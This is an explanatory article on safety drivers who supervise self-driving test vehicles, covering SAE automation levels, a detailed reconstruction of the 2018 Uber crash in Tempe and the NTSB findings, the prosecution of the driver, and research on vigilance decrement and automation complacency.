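# Safety drivers in self-driving vehicle tests: attention, monitoring interfaces and automation complacency

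## What a safety driver does and why tests depend on one

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test vehicle, supervises its automated driving and takes over when the automation falls short. Companies employ safety drivers while they develop an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software meant to do the whole driving task within set conditions. Uber called its safety drivers "vehicle operators" and later "mission specialists", Waymo calls them "specialists", and engineering standards use the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

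For most of a shift, the safety driver watches without touching the controls while the vehicle changes lanes, turns, overtakes and stops at traffic lights. The driver is needed in the few seconds when the automation is about to make a mistake, and nobody can predict when that will happen. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian after its safety driver had looked away from the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also describes in detail how Uber set up the safety driver's job. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 vehicle operators for 40 test cars.

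### Three people who supervise automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). For the person in the driver's seat, the main difference is whether they have to supervise the driving. According to a chart by SAE International (2021), that person must supervise constantly at Levels 0 to 2, and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. At Level 3, the person must drive when the feature requests it. Features at Levels 4 and 5 never require the person to take over, but Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, while Level 5 features work under all conditions.

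Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), these duties depend on the design of the system, not on what people actually do. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver.

A car owner with driver assistance has a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. The owner has bought a finished product, and no employer trains them or checks afterwards where they were looking.

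A safety driver supervises an unfinished automated driving system. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming at Level 4. The people on board a finished Level 4 car would have nothing to do, and NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety standards, describes them as passengers. The prototype, however, needs somebody who watches it at least as closely as a Level 2 driver watches the road. A test vehicle's level therefore describes what its developer hopes to build and indicates very little about how much help the vehicle needs today. SAE also distinguishes a safety driver, who may not wait for the car's request to drive, from the user of a finished Level 3 car, who may. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) likewise covers test drivers of Level 3 to 5 prototypes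 and leaves out tests of Level 1 and 2 features.

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, have led to other supervisory jobs. A safety monitor is an employee who rides along, sometimes without a steering wheel or pedals within easy reach. When Tesla began its Austin trial in 2025, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to come to Dallas* (2025). Other staff work remotely, and SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which a person helps the vehicle without driving it. Much less is public about the remote jobs. SAE left remote test driving out of its 2020 guidance on the ground that too little was known about it to give even preliminary advice.

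### Why developers test with a human as the last safeguard

Developers expect an unfinished ADS to fail. The NTSB regards this as normal for any technology under development, but notes that an ADS makes its errors on public roads, among people who have no part in the test. It concludes that developers must anticipate failures and provide several layers of protection against them. The safety driver is the last layer, for when the software misses a hazard and nothing else in the vehicle intervenes.

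The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry document, calls for developers to evaluate a system in component tests, in simulation and on closed tracks before testing it on streets. Those earlier tests mostly cover situations that somebody thought to include. On streets, the system also meets what engineers call edge cases, which are rare situations at the margin of what it can handle. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a general consensus that vehicles will need a human supervisor for edge cases in the short to medium term.

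A safety driver covers for weaknesses the developer already knows about as well as ones it hasn't found yet. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends giving crews a list of the system's known limitations in the briefing before a trip.

In comments to the US Department of Transportation in December 2018, the NTSB wrote that road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and asked for an approach that defines system safety before pilot tests begin on the road. This position allows for safety drivers, but having one on board would not excuse a developer from showing beforehand that the vehicle is fit for the road.

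Gerling Konrad and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, calculate how often failures go uncorrected by multiplying the automation's failure rate by the share of failures the supervisor does not correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that a prototype fails dangerously once in 1,000 miles and its safety driver catches 99 failures in 100. One failure then gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make failures ten times rarer but the driver, who now hardly ever sees one, catches only 9 in 10, one failure still gets through every 100,000 miles. Whether attention falls that steeply is an empirical question, but Gerling Konrad and colleagues warn that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium explains that rarer failures require the driver to stay vigilant for longer stretches.

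Companies plan to stop using safety drivers eventually, and by late 2026 the larger US programmes used them for an initial period in a new city or with a new vehicle. Waymo told PhillyVoice's *Waymo moves closer to rolling out its self-driving cars in Philly* (2025) that in every city it validates performance during a period of automated driving with specialists behind the wheel. The Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reported that this period ended in Detroit in the second half of 2026, after months with monitors on board. Uber, Lucid and the software developer Nuro began testing with a driver behind the wheel in December 2025 and started driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026).

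Some places already have driverless rides, including San Antonio, where both Waymo and Tesla offer them (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). This suggests that newcomers, and established companies entering a city for the first time, are the most likely to have safety drivers at the end of 2026.

### The job step by step

Uber's procedures at the time of the Tempe crash gave the operator four duties: monitor the road and the automated driving system (ADS), take control in an emergency, keep hands and foot ready, and report unusual events. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium reduces the job to anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. Both descriptions barely cover the step in between, when the operator has to judge whether the ADS will handle the situation.

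A safety driver watches the road for pedestrians, signals and other cars, as any driver does. The safety driver also has the separate task of watching the system, checking, for example, whether the car has begun to slow for a cyclist or is lining up for the correct lane. While Uber's vehicle was moving, the tablet on its centre console displayed the route and the vehicle's movement, so the operator had to judge much of this from how the car behaved.

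The safety driver must then judge whether the automation will cope. A car that has not yet braked for a pedestrian may be about to brake or may have failed to detect them, and for a moment the driver cannot tell which. Training can reduce this uncertainty. The consortium wants safety drivers to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor, and to practise on a closed course with faults that instructors deliberately introduce. It also wants people who like new technology but do not trust it naively, and who expect failure even after a long run of success.

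A safety driver who notices a problem must still decide when to take over. Taking over early interrupts the test and may hide what the system would have done, but waiting too long risks a crash. The consortium wants training that lets drivers take control before a situation becomes unsafe. Under Uber's emergency procedure, the operator was to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the system had erred or misclassified an object. That is a lot to judge in a second or two, and the consortium's rule seems safer because waiting for certainty uses up braking time.

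Taking control is comparatively simple. An Uber operator could end automated driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. To shorten the movement, the company required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

Last, the safety driver records what happened so that the developer can learn from failures. Uber's operators could tag three kinds of event on the tablet: something of interest outside, such as a stopped school bus; an odd action by the ADS; or a fault in the equipment on board. After a takeover, two icons appeared for 10 seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a harmless takeover, usually prompted by unusual system behaviour. The software limited tagging to one or two touches while the vehicle was moving. Each tag still takes the operator's eyes off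 the road, and the NTSB counted tagging among the added demands on an operator working alone.

A person driving manually makes small steering corrections all the time because they see and feel the car drift. If they look away for too long, the car soon wanders towards the edge of the lane, which gives them a strong reason to look back. With an ADS engaged, the car holds its lane whether or not anyone is looking. A safety driver can therefore neglect the task for minutes without any sign of it in the vehicle's motion, provided that nothing goes wrong in that time.

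Researchers have named two ways this kind of monitoring gets worse. Automation complacency occurs when an operator monitors an automated system too little and so is worse at detecting its failures. Vigilance decrement occurs when people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them.

### Four ways control passes to the human

In a takeover, the human resumes steering, braking or both from the automation. Engineers often call any switch from automated to manual driving a disengagement, whether the human or the automation initiates it. California's regulations use the word only for switches that follow a failure of the technology or that safety requires. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the term because of the confusion.

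In the mildest case, the safety driver chooses to take over, perhaps because a situation ahead looks awkward or the car has done something odd. No alert sounds, and the driver may have plenty of time to act.

The system initiates a planned exit from automated driving. Uber's ADS worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance, so the vehicle sounded an alert when a trip was about to leave the mapped area. If the operator did not respond, the vehicle sounded a second alert and began to slow down gradually when the system disengaged.

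Drivers cannot prepare in this way for a sudden fault. When a sensor malfunctioned or the data-recording equipment stopped working, Uber's system sounded an alert at the same moment it disengaged. The driver had to take control of a moving car immediately, but at least knew that something had happened. On the Tempe trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later.

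In a silent failure, the automation does not recognise its own mistake and so gives no alert. The car continues smoothly, at the same speed, towards something it has misread or not detected. This is the hardest case for the safety driver because nothing prompts them to act, as an alert would for an announced exit or fault. They have to notice the hazard, notice that the car is not responding to it, and decide to overrule a system that appears to be working normally. If they are looking elsewhere, no alert will draw their attention back to the road. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure at any point on the Tempe trip.

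The software may also give no warning even when it has detected a danger. If Uber's ADS detected an emergency that required braking harder than a set limit, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The NTSB found that the operator received no alert when the delay began. Uber relied on the operator to have seen the hazard already.

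## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the SUV. She was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

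### The last six seconds

The SUV recorded its sensor data, the software's decisions and video of the driver. The NTSB used these records to work out what the ADS and Vasquez were each doing in the seconds before impact. Most of the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Investigators used the video to judge where Vasquez was looking, so the times of her glances are approximate.

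| Time before impact | Vehicle | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Reaches 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Lidar registers an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | The software classes her as a vehicle, again stationary | Looking down |
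| 3.9 s | The software expects this "vehicle" to continue along the lane to the SUV's left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | The software classes her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | The software registers an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
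| 1.2 s | The software registers a bicycle in the SUV's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking remains off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Automated driving ends at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Still moving at 37 mph | Brakes |

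The ADS detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but failed to predict where she was going. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the goal assigned to its class. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in the left lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the few seconds of data that would have shown Herzberg walking across the road. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. It therefore planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around her as if she were standing still, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that plan to work.

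The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training used motorised dummies to rehearse such crossings.

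When the ADS recognised the emergency, it could not have prevented a collision without braking harder than its limit of 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity). This triggered the one-second delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. When the delay ended, preventing the collision still required braking beyond the limit, and Uber had not designed the ADS to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. So the ADS sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The SUV had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn at the next junction.

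Vasquez last looked down just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and she kept looking down for nearly the whole time the software was misinterpreting Herzberg. She looked up without any prompt from the vehicle, whose alert came about 0.8 seconds later. Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, reported a police finding that Vasquez looked up only half a second before the crash. By either estimate, she had no time to stop. Video from the front of the SUV shows Herzberg turning her head towards it about one second before impact, so she and Vasquez may have noticed the danger at almost the same time.

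### The gaze record

The final glance lasted about five seconds, which was not unusual for that trip. The NTSB analysed almost 39 minutes of driver-facing video recorded on public roads, and the SUV was moving for 31.5 of those minutes. Vasquez spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, the longest 6.9 seconds.

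Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue. A car at the speed limit there covers a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB looked for other explanations and excluded most of them. Vasquez had a valid licence and had completed Uber's three-week training programme and later refresher classes. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. She had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and had had time for seven hours' sleep the night before, although she had also made a round trip of more than 200 miles to Tucson before her shift.

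The evidence that she was free of alcohol and drugs is weaker, because nobody tested her, even though Uber's policy required a test after a crash. A police specialist in recognising drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds to take a blood sample.

Of everything in her history, her familiarity with the route best suggests why she looked away. In a separate concurring statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed how much she looked away to her having made the same trip successfully 73 times. That is plausible, but investigators had gaze data for only one evening and found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed earlier video of her. It is therefore unknown whether her attention declined over repeated trips or she had looked away from the start.

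Herzberg was probably easier to see from the driver's seat than in the video from the front of the SUV, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable because she appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person there could see considerably more than the camera had recorded. Four days after the crash, police drove the same SUV towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle at the edge of the road. The officer driving reported seeing the other officer from 637 feet away. This test was easier than the real situation, since the SUV was travelling at 5 mph and its driver presumably knew what to look for. But investigators also found that nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat at any point after the radar detected Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had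 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and concluded that the operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

### The Volvo systems that were off

The XC90 had two factory-installed systems that might have helped. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when the operator drove Uber's SUV manually but switched off when the operator engaged the ADS.

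Volvo and Uber both considered the two sets of equipment incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands from its own system and Uber's. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle to estimate what the factory systems would have done. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no reaction from the driver, the SUV missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

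The simulation came from the system's manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady pace. Volvo's pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. However, independent evidence supports the simulation's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or was moving much more slowly when it hit.

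The factory warning alone might not have been enough. It would have come more than two seconds before Uber's alert, while Vasquez was still looking down, and given her 2.5 seconds to react. When the ADS alerted her to a disengagement earlier in the trip, she took 3 seconds to resume control, though she might have reacted faster to a more urgent signal. Automatic braking would have been more valuable in this case because it did not depend on her.

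The NTSB criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo systems without replacing all their functions. In some respects Uber's ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than those systems. Because the factory braking was off and the ADS's own braking was restricted, only Vasquez could have stopped the SUV in the last second or so.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...".

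The board then listed contributing factors. Three concerned Uber, which had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its operators and no adequate ways of dealing with automation complacency. It traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.

Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk was another factor. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB thought this had possibly affected her perception and judgement. The road layout may also have contributed. A brick feature in the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to where she crossed, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

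The last factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state let companies test vehicles with an operator on board without applying for permission or meeting any special conditions.

The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages. People outside the agency tend to overlook this distinction between its findings and a verdict. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), for example, said the board had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause".

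### What Vasquez was looking at

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that just before the crash her attention had been on the tablet that operators used to interact with the ADS. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat.

The records contradict much of this. The tablet's log shows that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes of the trip, and that nothing it displayed in that time required her input. Video from the garage shows her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. A streaming company's records show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

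Her lawyers later gave a different account. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reported that they wrote to prosecutors that she had been monitoring work messages on her work phone, not watching television. At a 2023 court hearing, NHPR reported, they said the work phone was on her right knee and *The Voice* was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. On this account, she could hear the show but was not watching it.

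The evidence does not fully exclude that version. The streaming records show that a programme was playing, but not whether anyone was watching it. The camera recorded the direction of Vasquez's eyes, but the place where she had put the phone was out of view. The NTSB inferred what she was looking at from the direction of her gaze, the garage video and the streaming records. That inference is reasonable, and the lawyers' version is also weaker because it differs from what she first told investigators about both phones and the tablet.

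Whether the safety driver was reading messages on her knee or watching a show makes little difference to the crash itself, since she would have seen no more of the road either way. Reading messages may also have broken Uber's policy, which the NTSB summarises as no phone use and no texting, without mentioning an exception for company phones. The difference matters much more for blame, because checking work messages, unlike watching a talent show, could have been a misguided attempt to do her job.

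### The prosecution

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death* reported that Polk also doubted the accuracy of the collision video. Her doubts fit the federal investigators' findings on visibility at the site.

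The decision on whether to charge Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. The county attorney, Allister Adel, issued a statement calling distracted driving an important issue, according to Engadget's *Uber backup driver charged with negligent homicide in self-driving accident*. Vasquez pleaded not guilty, and the court released her with an ankle monitor (Connecticut Public, 2020).

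Her lawyers then asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, which they said had not heard critical information, according to Phoenix New Times. The letter reported by ABC15 accused police and prosecutors of presenting clearly false information about the television programme.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, so no jury weighed the competing accounts of the phones. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation; her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Albert Morrison, for the defence, argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by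 sending her out without a second employee.

Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor stopped the company's tests in the state. But Vasquez was the only party to the crash charged with a crime.

### The dispute over blame

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, accepts nearly all of the federal investigation but rejects its conclusion. The NTSB stated that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. It found that Uber had put Vasquez in this position without effective safeguards. Green argues that, given these findings, it made no sense for the NTSB to name her as the probable cause and list Uber only among the contributing factors.

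Green thinks the explanation lies in how safety agencies use the term "probable cause." In his reading, it means the last event in the chain that could have changed the outcome, and anything earlier is a contributing factor. This definition almost guarantees that the probable cause will be the conduct of the person at the controls. He would ask instead who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had months to plan its tests, and Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds at best. Green adds that the board applied its own rule inconsistently, since Herzberg's actions came just as late in the chain as Vasquez's.

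Green's argument about how the NTSB ranked the failures is persuasive. The NTSB report gives no definition that would explain why one failure counts as the probable cause and another only as a contributing factor, and readers naturally assume that the probable cause is more important.

His defence of Vasquez herself is weaker. He argues that she was entitled to expect a timely alert, because a Level 3 system prompts the human to take over when it meets a problem. That is true of a finished Level 3 car, but Uber's vehicle was a prototype, and the company's procedures required the operator to notice hazards herself. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, also treats the SUV as Level 3. It asks whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez had to do so only because she looked up so late.

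Green also calls it "nonsense" to expect anyone to watch the same road with full attention for 73 laps. Few people would disagree, but Vasquez did much more than let her mind wander. Uber covered its ban on phones in the first week of training and treated a breach as grounds for dismissal. Arizona law also forbids drivers to view television images at the wheel. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The timing supports this judgement, because she had set up the phone in the garage and the programme started about three minutes before the SUV reached a public road. The tedium of that evening's drive therefore cannot explain her decision. If her lawyers were right that she was only listening to the programme, she was not deliberately watching television, but she would still have been reading a phone while supervising a moving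 test vehicle.

Overconfidence built up over earlier laps could still explain why using the phone seemed safe to her. That would reduce her blame somewhat but not remove it, because she could have left the phone in her bag, however dull the work was.

Her breach of the rule also does little to excuse Uber. A company that employs hundreds of people to watch a car drive itself has to expect that some will pick up a phone, and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the same rule. It still ran its tests in a way that meant one person's lapse could kill someone. Landsberg saw the same complacency in the company as in its driver. In his account, Uber took the second employee out of its cars partly because the tests had been going so well.

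## Why attention declines when the automation works well

There are several reasons why people stop watching a machine that works. Some become overconfident after earlier laps, and some get worse at spotting rare signals as a watch goes on. Others tire because they have too little to do, or look in the right direction while thinking about something else. Several of these problems can occur on the same shift and may look alike from outside, but they probably need different remedies. A rest break can help a tired observer but is unlikely to change the mind of a driver who has decided that the car does not need watching.

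### The clock test and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrew searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They had thorough training and obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

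In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later experimenters found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

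In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate reviewed about 75 years of research on how attention declines during prolonged monitoring. They report that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline by interrupting the watch with a telephone call, giving people a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. These results suggest that an instruction to concentrate is a poor main safeguard. They also suggest that the decline is not a character defect, as does the later discovery that jumping spiders show it too.

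An observer may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from the background, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, the first is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. With a stricter criterion, people miss more real signals but also raise fewer false alarms. In a test vehicle, a driver who would have taken over at the start of the shift when the car was slow to brake might later wait to see what it does.

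Experimenters consistently find that the criterion gets stricter over time. They have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also falls. Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded in 1977 that a loss of sensitivity was not very likely in typical tasks. In 1995, See and colleagues compared 138 experimental conditions and found some loss in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are too short or too easy to measure this properly. If people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, that number has almost no room to fall, so a stricter criterion shows up in the calculations as a loss of sensitivity.

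People may also stop paying attention entirely for a while. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and found evidence of lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and scarce false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall, but they think it goes too far to deny that any real loss occurs. The difference matters for safety drivers because slightly lower sensitivity would mainly affect how well they detect faint or ambiguous hazards, whereas during a lapse they could miss a pedestrian in plain view.

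Part of what looks like declining attention may be a sensible adjustment by the observer. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, and they report signals less readily once they learn how rare they are. A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea.

### Exhausted or bored

Psychologists have two main explanations for the rest of the decline. The resource explanation is that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. The underload explanation is that the work is so monotonous that people disengage from it.

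The two accounts imply different remedies. An employer should lighten or shorten the task if observers are exhausted, but giving them more relevant work might help if they are bored. An experimenter can test the accounts by making the task harder and seeing whether people get worse or better at it.

Observers usually detect fewer signals when the events they have to inspect come faster, and when they cannot predict where or when a signal will appear. They also tend to describe the work as demanding and stressful, which suggests that they have not merely disengaged.

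Some evidence points the other way. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that some extra mental work helped, but more than a fairly low level made performance worse and brought the decline back. The chapter calls the problem "perplexing", which still seems fair. Klein and Feltmate agree with earlier reviewers that no single explanation is enough, because each theory is partly true and several causes can operate at once.

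### A simulated automated drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), tested whether drivers' attention also declines when they monitor an automated vehicle. Participants sat in a simulated vehicle for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that its automation would not detect. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they detected. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing and found it hard to stay engaged.

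The three researchers then tried to find out whether overload or boredom was responsible. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) announced this follow-up study, which involved 60 licensed drivers, most of them young. The simulated car kept its lane at 60 mph on a straight, foggy road. Other cars were stopped at the intersections, and about one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the participant's lane. The participant had to press a button on the steering wheel for each car that stuck out. Each stopped car was visible for only about a third of a second.

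A stopped car appeared every two seconds for half the participants and every four seconds for the other half. Some participants knew which side of the road the next car would be on, while others had to watch both sides. The researchers collected participants' phones and watches before the drive and did not tell them how long it would last.

Participants detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. Across all groups, detections fell mainly between the first ten minutes and the second. The researchers concluded that overload was the likelier cause, but their results only partly fit that conclusion. The resource account also predicts a steeper decline in harder conditions. Detections fell by 20 percent in the hardest condition and 6 percent in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that they may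 have had too few participants.

They also relied on a measured loss of sensitivity as evidence of exhaustion, but the measure, A′, is open to doubt. In simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ dropped when an observer's criterion moved away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stayed the same. Participants in the follow-up became more reluctant to report hazards as the drive went on, so some of the measured loss could be an artefact.

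A more basic problem is that the task bears little resemblance to a safety driver's shift. It required a judgement about a few inches of bumper every two to four seconds, from a glimpse lasting a third of a second, which few streets demand. That may well have worn people out. The researchers acknowledge that their simple road may not represent real driving, and that earlier work on manually driven cars pointed to underload as the greater concern.

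Even so, the two studies are strong evidence that attention can decline even when people have no phone to distract them and are trying to do the job. The Tempe crash is a poor example because Vasquez had set up her phone in the garage. Declining vigilance could still have made things worse later.

### Too little to do

Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by a long, monotonous period with little to control. It differs from fatigue after sustained effort and from sleepiness after a short night. The NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was fatigued, but its evidence was mainly about her sleep and her hours, and is less useful for judging the effect of sitting at the wheel of a car that steers itself.

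Designers often automate a task to reduce workload, but Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that people perform best when a task's demands roughly match the attention they have available. Their theory is that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the task demands little. If so, a rested driver who is watching the road might still respond badly to a sudden emergency, because demand rises faster than capacity can recover. The theory would explain why an easy job can be risky, but it is difficult to test because nobody can measure attentional capacity directly.

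A driver whose mind is wandering may be alert but busy thinking about something other than the road. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett proposed that observers miss many signals because they are not attending to the display at all. In a laboratory record, looking away, dozing off and daydreaming all appear as a stretch with no responses. In a car they are quite different. NTSB investigators could estimate from video how long Vasquez looked down, but not how much she was thinking about the road while her eyes were on it. The 34 percent of moving time she spent looking down is therefore a minimum for her inattention.

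Lisanne Bainbridge connected several of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. She observed that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. That usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. People are poor at monitoring, and operators also get less practice at the manual skills they need most when something unusual goes wrong.

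*Attention-Boosting Protocols*, an online essay about jobs that involve keeping watch, reports Bainbridge's view that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. She based this on vigilance research, and the figure agrees well with Mackworth's. Attention declines gradually, however, starting before the half-hour mark. In three sets of laboratory results that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, people still detected more than half the signals after 80 minutes or longer. That might be adequate for a production-line inspector, but it would be far too low for a safety driver watching for pedestrians.

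Bainbridge's argument applies especially to prototype cars. As engineers fix the failures they know about, the ones left for the safety driver to catch are increasingly those nobody predicted.

### Complacency and the competing task

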